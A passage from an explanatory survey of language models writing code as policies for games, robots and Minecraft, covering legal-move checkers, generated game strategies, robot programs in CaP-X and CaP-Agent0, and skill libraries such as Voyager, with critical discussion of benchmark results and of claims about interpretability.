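In a chess competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Lou and colleagues had the same model write code to prevent them. For each game, the model writes two functions. "propose_action" takes the board as text and returns a move, and "is_legal_action" takes a board and a move and returns true or false.

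The finished code can check the model's moves, choose every move itself, or give the model a set of legal moves to rank.

The search for this code keeps its versions in a tree, where each version branches into attempts to improve it. For the checking form, a version's score is the fraction of its moves that were legal. The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to refine. It draws a random but plausible estimate of each version's promise, based on the evidence so far, and refines the version with the highest estimate. A version with a mediocre score and few attempts behind it will sometimes be chosen, so the search is less likely to get stuck on a high-scoring design that cannot be repaired.

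To test a version, Lou and colleagues run ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps each, and stop when the code crashes or makes an illegal move. They send up to five of the failed steps back to the model with their error messages. If "is_legal_action" accepted the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If "is_legal_action" correctly rejected the move, the model revises only "propose_action".

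They did this for 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text games, after removing any lists of available moves from the text. Training took an average of 14.5 rounds in the 32 games they used for later comparisons, and 64 rounds in chess. They then ran each program for 1,000 steps on each of ten new random seeds, and every move was legal in all 145 games.

That test doesn't prove the code correct, because ten thousand moves cover a tiny share of the positions in chess, and an error in a rare rule such as en passant capture might never come up. The code also did worse in actual play. When it checked Gemini-2.5-Flash's moves, some illegal moves still got through in seven of the 16 one-player games. In FifteenPuzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, 96.59% of moves were legal, up from 84.70% without the code. Illegal moves probably got through because the checker was tested during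 training on moves from "propose_action", and the language model makes different mistakes.

Even so, the checker raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's average reward on the one-player games from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. In the two-player games, the smaller model with the checker had the better record against Gemini-2.5-Pro in nine of 16.

### A game player with no model in it

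For the form in which code chooses every move, the score must also reflect how well the policy plays:

H = 0 if the policy makes an illegal move, and H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise

Here r is the game's reward, which is between 0 and 1 and arrives only at the end. A policy that plays legally but earns no reward has an H of 0.5, so it always ranks above one that breaks the rules. After an average of 89.4 rounds, the policies for the 16 one-player games had an average H of 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.88.

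In the evaluation, they averaged 0.870 and made no illegal moves. GPT-5.2-High, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length before each move, averaged 0.844. Both had perfect scores in eight games, and the table shows their scores in the other eight.

| Game | Code policy | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| PegJump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| FifteenPuzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |
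| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |

The code policy won three games, lost five and tied eight. Its higher average depends on PegJump, a peg-solitaire puzzle in which 22% of GPT-5.2-High's moves were illegal. Without that game, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. To save money, Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game, compared with 20 times for the code, so the small differences may be noise.

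The large difference is in cost. The GPT-5.2 runs at both reasoning settings cost about $640, while the finished code costs almost nothing to run.

Among these baselines, the Gemini 2.5 models came out in 2025 and GPT-5.2 came out that December. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since Lou and colleagues published in March 2026. A newer model would probably play better, but it might also write better policies, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

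Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this experiment because a good move depends on what the opponent will do. Programs for such games often search through possible sequences of moves during play. The generated code would also need a working model of the game's rules to do this, which is difficult to write for text games.

Lou and colleagues wanted legal play at low cost, and they did not test whether people could understand the code. They print most of the Minesweeper policy, which is long but possible to follow. It opens a cell near the centre and then looks for cells that must be safe. For example, if one clue requires one mine among cells a and b, and another requires one mine among a, b and c, then c is safe. When no cell is certain, the policy picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. For cells that touch no clue, the estimate assumes the board has ten mines, which a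 comment in the code calls standard for an 8-by-8 grid. On a board with more mines, the policy would underestimate the danger of those cells. A reader can spot this flaw in the code in advance, even if the policy scores well on standard boards.

### Writing replies to opponents

The generator can also write policies for two-player games if it sees the opponents' code. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, start from an established method that builds up a set of policies round by round. Each round works out how the existing policies fare against one another and finds an equilibrium mixture σ, a way of choosing among them at random that none of them can beat on average. It then adds a new policy that does as well as possible against this mixture:

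π* = arg max E[u(π, π′)], with the opponent π′ drawn from σ

Here u is the payoff to π. The "oracle" in the title is whatever supplies π*, which is normally a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. Hennes and colleagues instead have Gemini 2.5 Pro write π* as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the mixture or a plain-language summary of that code.

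They compared three ways of using the generator over 20 rounds. It could write one program per round, revise a program up to ten times if the program lost to the mixture, or work inside AlphaEvolve, a large evolutionary system from Google DeepMind that follows the same approach as FunSearch.

One test was games of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. Choosing each move at random with equal probability can't lose on average, but it fails to exploit weak opponents. The overall score in the table is the average result minus the worst loss to any one opponent.

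| Player | Average result | Worst loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with revision | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, one attempt per round | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Neural policies, same outer loop | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model predicting each throw (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Regret minimization, a game-learning algorithm | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

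The code policies did far better than the neural policies, but choosing moves at random with equal probability would have too, so this comparison is not very informative. The regret-minimization algorithm, whose result Hennes and colleagues took from earlier work, beat all the code policies overall. Gemma also did slightly better than the best code policy, but it needs a model call for each of the 1,000 throws. The generator needed information about the opponents to write good policies. Without it, its policies lost as many as 614 points to a single opponent.

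Hennes and colleagues also used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, played for 100 hands. The AlphaEvolve version scored 44.9 overall, compared with 39.8 for a near-optimal equilibrium strategy and −45.0 for the neural policies. But the test had only three opponents, two of which always call or always fold. This choice of opponents favoured the generated policies, because they adapt to such habits and the equilibrium strategy doesn't.

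One of the questions Hennes and colleagues set out to answer was whether the programs are demonstrably easier to interpret than neural policies. Their evidence is their own reading of the best ones. For the poker policy, it is fairly convincing. The program estimates how often the opponent folds and uses this to calculate the expected value of a raise:

value of a raise = P(fold) × pot + P(call) × expected result at showdown

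Against an opponent who always folds, P(fold) approaches 1 and the value approaches the size of the pot, whatever cards the policy holds, so a reader can predict that the policy will bluff constantly.

The best rock-paper-scissors program is hard to predict from its code. It runs 32 predictors on every throw and weights each prediction by the fifth power of the predictor's recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another has 32 times the influence. It also simulates what the opponent expects it to do. The comments explain each part, but nobody could work out the next throw without running the code on the whole history of the match. Hennes and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the program's throws.

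Lin and colleagues use a similar loop for cooperative games. The generator reads its partner's code and receives game records and error messages as feedback. It solved three small coordination games within a few steps, but on a harder food-gathering task its results were unstable and some of its programs failed to run. Lin and colleagues call the policies interpretable but didn't test this either.

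### Showing the generator what happened

A score gives the generator little information about what went wrong, so Hu and colleagues also give it a picture of the policy's behaviour. For Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft must touch down gently on a pad, they overlay frames from the descent in one image. For Car Racing, they draw the car's path on a map of the track and mark, at regular intervals, what the car could see.

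Each stored policy consists of its code, a short description of the idea behind it, its score and its picture. With two kinds of prompt, GPT-4o-mini writes a policy that differs from the stored ones. With two others, it revises a stored policy's logic or its constants based on the picture. The search keeps the best 16 policies and makes 2,000 requests to the model, which together cost about $0.42 for Car Racing.

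Hu and colleagues compared this with a text-only version of the loop and with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies. They gave each method the same number of episodes. A Lunar Lander score above 1 means that every landing was safe, and the Car Racing score is the percentage of the track completed.

| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
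|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with pictures | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Code, text only | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

The code matched PPO closely on both tasks, but it had two advantages. It started from hand-written policies, and the search selected programs by the score shown in the table, while PPO trained on the simulator's default reward. Without a hand-written starting policy, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 in training on Lunar Lander, and the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013.

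The pictures mattered most in Car Racing, and they can also show behaviour that the score does not reflect. On one track, a policy from the text-only search completed the whole course but swung far off the road at the last turn before coming back. The policy from the search with pictures got the same perfect score and followed the road.

To assess readability, Hu and colleagues gave the generated policies to 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds, who reported that they could understand the code and found the comments especially helpful. This is weak evidence, since people can think they understand a program and still wrongly predict what it will do. The students apparently did not have to predict what a policy would do, and they had no neural policy or uncommented program to compare it with.

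### Letting an optimizer set the numbers

Language models are better at writing the structure of a controller than at choosing its constants, so a good design can score badly because of one poor number. Bosio and colleagues give the two jobs to different tools, much as Verma and colleagues' search did when it regrew templates from a grammar and fitted their constants separately. In the new version, the generator replaces the grammar:

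maximize over programs [ maximize over constants θ of R(program, θ) ]

The generator writes a complete program, and a script then replaces every number in it with an adjustable parameter, usually fewer than 20. An evolution strategy tunes these parameters by repeatedly making a small random change and keeping it if the total reward doesn't fall. After 100 trials, the program enters the database with the best values found. The database treats programs that differ only in their numbers as the same program, so the generator isn't given near-duplicates.

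The generator was the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small open model. With the same computing time, adding the optimizer raised the reward on all five simulated tasks, where the maximum was 1,000. The reward rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 575 to 755 for catching a ball in a cup. The gains were proportionally larger for walking robots such as the four-legged Unitree A1, which went from 33.8 to 152.5. The optimizer runs on the CPU while the model generates code on GPUs, so the tuning adds almost no time. Bosio and colleagues did not compare these rewards with those of neural policies.

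They describe the policies as interpretable and point out that each has fewer than 35 lines. They did not test this with readers. The pendulum policy supports their claim:

```
if abs(angle) > pi / 6.512:
    action = sign(speed)
else:
    action = 9.437 * sin(angle) - 2.746 * speed
```

When the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the policy pushes it in the direction it is already moving, which builds up the swing. Closer to upright, the policy switches to a formula that balances the pendulum.

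Other policies are misleading despite being short. The ball-and-cup policy applies a correction if the absolute distance between two positions is greater than −12.071. An absolute value is never negative, so the correction always applies. Someone skimming the code would think the cup reacts only when the ball is far enough away. Bosio and colleagues acknowledge that a person who knows the range of each variable could simplify the programs further.

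The policy for a running robot called Cheetah has a worse problem. Its header describes the observation as eight positions followed by nine velocities. The program names the fourth, fifth and sixth numbers "vel", although all three are positions. It names the next three "ang_vel", but only the last of them is a velocity. The robot still runs at 2.5 metres per second, because the names don't affect the reward. A reader who trusts the names would conclude that all five commands the policy computes respond to velocities, when four of them respond to positions.

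## Letting a language model write code while it acts

The policies in the previous section were complete before they ran. A code-as-policy agent keeps its generator running during the task and has it write programs for the situation at hand. *TAMPAgent* (2026), which presents a rival planning method, calls this the paradigm behind most current robot systems that use language-model agents. The agent works in a loop:

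1. The generator receives an instruction, such as "put the red cube on the green cube", a list of primitives with their documentation, and usually some description of the scene.
2. It writes a program that calls those primitives.
3. The harness runs the program to the end, and the robot moves.
4. The generator receives the printed output and any error messages. It then writes another program or declares the task finished.

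### Reading a robot program

The program below stacks one cube on another. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present it in *CaP-X* as the output of a small language model they trained for such tasks. This version shortens the names in the code and omits the comments.

```
red_pos, _, red_size = get_object_pose("red cube", return_bbox_extent=True)
green_pos, _, green_size = get_object_pose("green cube", return_bbox_extent=True)
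place_pos = green_pos + [0, 0, red_size[2]/2 + green_size[2]/2]
grasp_pos, grasp_quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(grasp_pos, grasp_quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(place_pos, (0, 0, 1, 0), z_approach=0.1)
open_gripper()
```

A reader can check that the steps are in the right order: find both cubes, grip the red one, carry it over, let go. The third line adds half the height of each cube. If both cubes are 4 centimetres high, the gripper lets go 4 centimetres above the centre of the green cube, which is where the centre of the red cube belongs. This works only if the gripper holds the red cube by its middle. If it closes 1 centimetre higher, the robot will try to push the red cube 1 centimetre into the green one. The program also never checks that the grip succeeded, so if the cube slips out, the robot will still cross the table and open its empty gripper over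 the green cube.

Two of the functions, "get_object_pose" and "sample_grasp_pose", rely on neural networks when the robot works from a camera. Fu and colleagues build such functions out of smaller ones, including the networks SAM 3, which outlines whatever a phrase names in an image, and Contact-GraspNet, which proposes and scores ways to grip an object. Moving the arm needs no network, because an ordinary numerical solver calculates the joint angles that put the hand in the right place.

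A correct line of code can produce a wrong result when the neural network it calls makes a mistake. In one set of simulated household tasks, Fu and colleagues found that SAM 3, when asked for "alphabet soup can", often outlined a nearby can of tomato sauce. Reading the code would not reveal this error, but their web interface displays each outline as the network returns it, so a person watching can catch the mistake during the run.

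Some programs leave a larger decision to a neural network. On one robot, the primitives include "query_vlm", which sends images and a question to Gemini-3-Pro, a large Google model. A program can use it to select which of several outlined objects to pick up, then branch on the answer. The code shows the question and the branches, but the model's answer determines which branch runs.

### Code as Policies and CodeAct

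*Code as Policies* set the pattern in 2022. Its prompts contained example commands, written as comments, each followed by the code that carries it out. The generator, an OpenAI model called code-davinci-002, then received a new command and continued in the same style. For a command to keep moving right until an apple came into view, it wrote this loop, shortened here to the sideways speed:

```
while not detect_object("apple"):
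    robot.set_velocity(y=0.1)
```

Many earlier systems had a language model choose from a fixed list of skills, so the model could not influence how the robot reacted between skills. Here the generated loop connects the object detector to the motors. A reader of the code can see that the robot will keep moving if no apple ever appears. The model could also turn vague words into numbers. When the next command was to do it again "but faster, to the left, and with a banana", it changed the sideways speed from 0.1 to −0.2.

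The model could write code that called functions that didn't exist yet. The harness found these undefined functions and had the model write each one, then did the same for any undefined functions in the new code. Writing code in layers also helped with ordinary programming problems. The method solved 39.8% of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, which was a record at the time.

The harness checked each program before running it and rejected any that contained imports, names beginning with two underscores, or calls to Python's "exec" or "eval". This check is meant to restrict the program to the functions it has been given. It doesn't test where the robot will move, so a program that swings the arm into a bystander would pass.

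*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, which brought the approach to software agents in general. These agents had usually requested one tool at a time in a fixed text format. An agent that writes Python can use a single action to loop over many items or pass one tool's result straight to another. Fu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that executable code is the better format for an agent's actions.

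### Removing the ready-made functions

In the early robot systems, it was hard to tell how much of the success came from the language model that wrote the code. The model in *Code as Policies* wrote its own function for stacking objects in order, but this function only calls "put_first_on_second" repeatedly. That primitive, which picks up one object and sets it on another, can itself be a trained neural policy.

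CaP-X separates the two contributions by giving the same models different primitives. Fu and colleagues report results for 12 language models but list 13. The strongest were Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. The seven core tasks are simulated: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, rebuilding a stack in a different order, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials per condition.

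| Programs per trial | Primitives | What the generator can learn about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| One | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator |
| One | High-level | Camera, through perception functions |
| One | Low-level, with usage examples | Camera, through perception functions |
| One | Low-level, without examples | Camera, through perception functions |
| Several | High-level | The same, plus printed output and errors |
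| Several | High-level | The same, plus output, errors and raw images |
| Several | High-level | The same, plus output, errors and a text description of each image |
| Several | Low-level, with usage examples | The same, plus output, errors and a text description of each image |

For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote reference programs using the same primitives. These programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. The models had to write their programs in one attempt, while the authors revised each of theirs until it was reliable, spending a few hours on each simple task and two to three weeks on each of the hardest, such as inserting the peg.

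With only one program per trial, no model using low-level primitives reached the human success rate. Average success was highest when the model had exact positions and high-level primitives. It fell when the robot had to rely on its camera, fell again with low-level primitives, and was lowest without usage examples. Programs written with low-level primitives crashed more often, but this explains only part of the drop, because many ran to the end and still failed.

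A program can fail this way because low-level primitives leave the geometry to the generator. To find out where a cube is, the program has to turn a pixel into a point in space:

x = (u − c) · z / f

Here u is the pixel's column, c is the column at the centre of the image, z is the distance from the depth camera, and f is the focal length in pixels. For a pixel 100 columns to the right of centre, at 1 metre and with a focal length of 500, x is 0.2 metres. That position is relative to the camera, so the program must also convert it to the robot's coordinates. If it skips the conversion, Python raises no error and the arm reaches for the wrong place. When Fu and colleagues left out ready-made functions for this kind of conversion, the models almost always wrote their own and sometimes got them wrong.

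### Several turns, and the trouble with images

Printed output lets the generator find some of these mistakes. In one run of the restacking task, the first program printed a grip position for the red cube that was about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, though the cube was almost 70 centimetres away. The next program added a check that used the cube's position instead if the grip was less than 20 centimetres from the base. A reader can see from the code that this repair is narrow, because a wrong grip 30 centimetres from the base would still pass the check.

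Giving models printed output and errors as feedback raised success for most of them, but adding raw camera images lowered it. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble using code and images together because they rarely train on code paired with pictures of what it made a robot do. Using a second model to describe the images in words worked better than raw images or printed output alone. The second model reports what has changed since the last turn and whether the task seems complete, and the code-writing model reads only that description.

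The comparison does not isolate the effect of using words, because Gemini-3-Pro always wrote the descriptions. Weaker generators therefore gained the vision of a stronger model as well as a different format. The result may also not hold for newer models. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra performed best, found that richer observations helped agents on short tasks.

With descriptions and several turns, Gemini-3-Pro did better using low-level primitives than it had using high-level primitives in a single program. It could also match its own results with high-level primitives over several turns. Extra attempts made up for much of what the hand-made functions had provided, but they took longer. For cube stacking, an average trial lasted 20.0 seconds with one program and high-level primitives, 60.8 seconds with several turns, and 113.6 seconds with several turns and descriptions.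 *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents using such strategies repeat the extra work in every episode, since they start afresh on the next task unless they store what they wrote.

Fu and colleagues combined these ideas in an agent called CaP-Agent0. It works with low-level primitives, receives text descriptions between turns, and can call nine helper functions collected from earlier successful programs. At each turn, it requests nine draft programs and has a model merge them into one. The merged programs tended to include fallbacks before anything had gone wrong, whereas a single draft added them after a failure.

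CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The version that drafts code with three different models succeeded in 97 of 100 trials at lifting a cube, 98 at stacking, 100 at wiping, 89 at restacking, 74 at the two-armed lift, 20 at the handover and none at inserting the peg, for an average of 68%. The human programs in this comparison had no second try, while CaP-Agent0 could look at the result and write new code. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of recovering during the task, not that the models write code as well as the engineers.

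The agent's judgement of its own success is another weak point. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that in such loops, verification is only the model's interpretation of an observation. Fu and colleagues saw agents misjudge whether a task was complete. They prompted the generator to distrust printed messages and demand evidence for every step, but average success fell from 68% to 65%.

### Training the generator

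A builder can also train the model that writes the code, as Fu and colleagues did with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder. Before training, the model's program for the stacking task found both cubes, moved the gripper to a point 5 centimetres above the green one, and opened it. The program never picked up the red cube, so anyone who read it could have predicted that it would fail.

Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of programs for the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely in future. The programs received exact positions from the simulator during training, because with a camera, a correct program might fail due to a bad outline and the model would learn to avoid that program. The table gives success rates with a camera, in percent, from 100 trials per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot arm.

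| Task | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25 | 80 | 93 |
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 4 | 44 | 73 |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30 | 93 | 100 |
| Lift a cube, real | 24 | 84 | 92 |
| Stack two cubes, real | 12 | 76 | 84 |

The trained model wrote the eight-line program near the start of this section. That program includes the missing grip, and it measures the cubes, where the earlier program assumed 5 centimetres. The model seems to have learned mostly how to order and combine the calls. Those calls are the same on the real robot, so the improvement carried over.

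A reward at the end of a run gives every step the same credit, including the useless ones. *CaPtain* (2026), which also trains small open models to write robot programs, therefore adds a critic that evaluates progress during the run. The critic is used only in training, which happens in a simulator that tracks where every object is and what the gripper is holding.

### Against vision-language-action models

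The main alternative to writing code is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three of these on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, the set that includes the soup can. LIBERO-PRO modifies existing tasks, for example by swapping the starting positions of two objects or by changing the instruction from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. Each task had 50 trials, and the table shows the fraction that succeeded.

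| Task group and change | CaP-Agent0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, new positions | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Goals, new positions | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Spatial relations, new positions | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Objects, new instruction | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Goals, new instruction | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Spatial relations, new instruction | 0.14 | 0.01 |

π0.5 comes from the company Physical Intelligence. The other two models, OpenVLA and π0, averaged 0.00 in every row.

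All of these success rates are low. The best in the table is below 40%, and CaP-Agent0's overall rate is below 20%. CaP-Agent0 did better than π0.5 under new instructions, but it still succeeded only about one time in six, while π0.5 almost never succeeded. Under new positions, π0.5 was ahead in two of the three groups.

The two systems also fail differently, which the averages don't show. With new positions in the goals group, π0.5 succeeded in at least 88% of trials on four tasks and in none on the other six. CaP-Agent0 succeeded at least once on eight of the ten tasks, but never in more than 66% of trials. Apart from wrong outlines, its failures came from gripping at an angle in crowded scenes, where the arm often knocked over other objects because it had no planner to avoid them.

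Reported scores are much higher for agents from later in 2026. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 72.0% on LIBERO-PRO for ASPIRE, an agent that writes code, diagnoses its failures and repairs its programs. This figure is not directly comparable with CaP-Agent0's average of 18% over the table, because CaP-Agent0 had no practice on these tasks, while ASPIRE gets 15 practice scenes for each one, according to *RAPID* (2026).

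Zhang, Huang and colleagues' own system scored 75.6% without writing any policy code. A model that can process images proposes a motion, gets a preview showing a translucent robot in the camera view, and adjusts the motion before the arm moves. The system also had help from written skills based on one expert demonstration for each of a related set of tasks. If this small lead holds up, a builder who wants readable programs may have to justify them on grounds other than performance. A log of the tool calls would show what the system did, but there is no program whose conditions someone could read beforehand.

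Hand-made primitives still affect these rankings. RAPID, which also writes code, came second to ASPIRE on the goals group with new positions. *RAPID* attributes the gap to tasks such as opening drawers, for which ASPIRE has a ready-made function that moves the hand along a line, while RAPID had to work out how to do them from a single practice scene. The comparison with neural policies is also becoming dated, because *RAPID* takes its figures for them from the original LIBERO-PRO paper. *LIBERO-Agent* gives its agents the least help. They send basic motion commands and have no high-level skills to call, and their performance dropped sharply on long tasks and on the harder short ones.

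### Short programs, long programs and the next program

High-level primitives make a program shorter but hide more of the robot's decisions. The eight-line stacking program calls "sample_grasp_pose" without showing how the robot chooses a grip. Fu and colleagues also print a program of about 170 lines, written with low-level primitives, that puts one cube on another and a tennis ball on top. It accepts only grips within about 37 degrees of vertical, and if it finds none, it widens the limit to 60 degrees. A reader who knows that the object has a fragile top could object to this rule before the program runs. The outlines and candidate grips still come from SAM 3 and Contact-GraspNet, so the extra 160 lines let a reader inspect the decisions around the networks but not the networks themselves.

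Low-level primitives also allow behaviour that a fixed high-level function rules out. In one program for wiping up a spill, a network called Molmo first points to the "brown spill" and SAM 3 outlines whatever is at that point. If Molmo finds nothing, the program prompts SAM 3 with "stain", and then with "brown liquid". A reader can see these fallbacks in the code, and can also see that the robot might wipe a brown mark on the table that was never a spill.

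Longer programs have more places where comments or printed messages can disagree with the code. In the program that stacks the ball, a comment describes a safety margin of 1 centimetre, but the code adds 1.5. Another program prints that it is evaluating the top 10 grips but then examines up to 20, so anyone relying on the printed log of that run would have the wrong number.

Whatever the primitives, a person can read only the programs that exist so far. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey of code generation from images, write one round of acting as

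O(t+1) = Env(π(O(t), G), O(t))

In round t, the agent observes O(t) and writes a script, π(O(t), G), to pursue its goal G. The script then runs in the world, Env. The next script depends on O(t+1), which isn't available until the current script finishes. A person could approve each script before it runs, but would have to do so every round, possibly reviewing 170 lines at a time while the robot waits.

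The primitives are fixed before the task begins. If the harness confines programs to them, a limit on speed or force inside "goto_pose" also applies to programs the generator hasn't written yet. With high-level primitives, a builder can set such limits in a few places. Low-level primitives give the generator more ways to move the robot, and each way needs its own limit.

An agent can also commit to more in advance. The agent in *TAMPAgent* writes a formal description of the problem, a plan, and scripts that fill in the plan's details. The code-as-policy agent it was compared with chooses its scripts one step at a time. The plan gives a reader some idea of what should come next, though the agent may revise it.

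*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) removes the problem by finishing the program before the robot starts work. A coding agent develops the program on the real robot, and can ask a person to guide the arms through a movement or test an idea in simulation. The program is then frozen, and no language model writes code while it runs. Across eight tasks, the frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, with average times per task ranging from about one to a little over two minutes. One of the tasks used to develop the method was plugging in a charger, which resembles the peg insertion that CaP-Agent0 never managed. The best program for this task took 2.6 hours to develop and succeeded in all 30 trials.

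Each variant of the method had only one development run on the charger, so the differences between variants are uncertain. One agent refined its program entirely in simulation, and the resulting code failed all 30 trials on the real robot because it couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind spots at close range. Although the whole program could be read beforehand, a reader would also have needed to know what the real camera can't see to predict this failure.

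## Storing and reusing code as a library of skills

Most of the agents in the previous section start each task from scratch, even if they have just solved a similar one. An agent with a skill library stores each function that works, along with a description, so that in later tasks it can look the function up and call it instead of writing it again.

### Voyager

The best-known early example plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play it by writing code, without changing the model's weights. The agent repeats five steps:

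1. **Propose.** GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, its surroundings and a list of finished and failed tasks, and suggests a next task that is not too hard.
2. **Write.** GPT-4 writes a function for the task. It can call ready-made functions for actions such as mining and crafting, as well as skills from the library. The prompt asks for code that is generic enough to use again.
3. **Test.** The function runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages and feedback such as "I need: 2 more planks". A second copy of GPT-4 judges from the agent's state whether the task succeeded and, if it didn't, suggests a fix. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
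4. **Store.** If the second copy approves, a cheaper model writes a description of the function. The system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and files the code under it.
5. **Retrieve.** For each new task, the system compares the embedding of a rough plan with the stored ones and adds the five closest skills to the prompt.

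Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues had to adapt those agents to Minecraft from methods for text tasks. A better test of the library is to compare Voyager with and without it. The table gives the average number of rounds to complete each task and the number of successful runs out of three.

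| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3 of 3) | 7 (3 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3) | never (0 of 3) |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword, new world | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
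| Compass, new world | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

For the last four tasks, the agent started in a fresh world with an empty inventory but kept the library from its earlier play. The library helped most on these tasks, and hardly at all for making the simplest tools. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts at these four tasks on its own but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library. With only three runs per task, the small differences are weak evidence.

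Other parts of the system also mattered. The number of items fell by 93% when the tasks came in random order, and by 73% without the second copy of GPT-4 that judged success. This judge sometimes missed a success, for example by not recognising that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. If it mistook a failure for a success, a faulty function would enter the library, because a skill is added as soon as the judge decides it has worked in one situation.

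### What reuse would save a reviewer

A library could also make an agent cheaper to inspect. Suppose ten programs each need 40 lines of code to grip a bowl. If each program has its own version, a reviewer must read 400 lines and watch for small differences between them. If all ten call the same stored function, the reviewer reads 40 lines once. In general:

lines saved = (n − 1) × length of the function, where n is the number of programs that call it

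Reviewing a stored function once, rather than in each program, saves effort only when more than one program calls it, and reviewing a function that no program calls is wasted effort. The saving also depends on a function that works in one program working in the others.

### Counting reuse in mathematics

An agent with a library may do better for reasons unrelated to reuse. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two mathematical systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and stores lemmas, small results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. TroVE solves mathematics problems by writing Python and stores helper functions.

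LEGO-Prover measures reuse by searching its successful proofs for the lemmas it had retrieved from its library, first by exact text and then by name alone, in case the model had edited the lemma. A lemma that appears in N + 1 proofs counts as reused N times, because its first appearance is not a reuse.

LEGO-Prover stored over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were in prompts that led to solutions. Only one was reused word for word, and only once. Searching by name instead raised the number of reused lemmas to six, each reused once. TroVE stored 15 functions over 3,201 test questions, and its correct solutions reused only two of them, one that checks for perfect squares and one that checks for primes, a total of three times.

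Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then prevented reuse. With a separate library for each problem, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer on a sample of 12. TroVE did better without reuse on three of the four subjects they tested. They attribute most of the original gains to LEGO-Prover retrying failed steps and to TroVE writing 15 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

Their follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), repeated the LEGO-Prover test with newer models and also looked for looser kinds of reuse. A model might copy a lemma and change a few words, so they scored each lemma against each solution:

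distance = (words deleted + words substituted) / words in the lemma

The score uses a distance, which is the fewest word changes that would make the lemma appear in the solution, divided by the number of words in the lemma. Extra words between the lemma's words don't count. If 5 words of a 20-word lemma have to change, the distance is 0.25. The baseline was lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. Retrieved lemmas were more likely than these to closely match one solution, so the models did draw on them, but they were no more likely to closely match two solutions. GPT-4o-mini copied a retrieved lemma word for word in 13 of its 189 solutions, but never copied the same lemma in two solutions.

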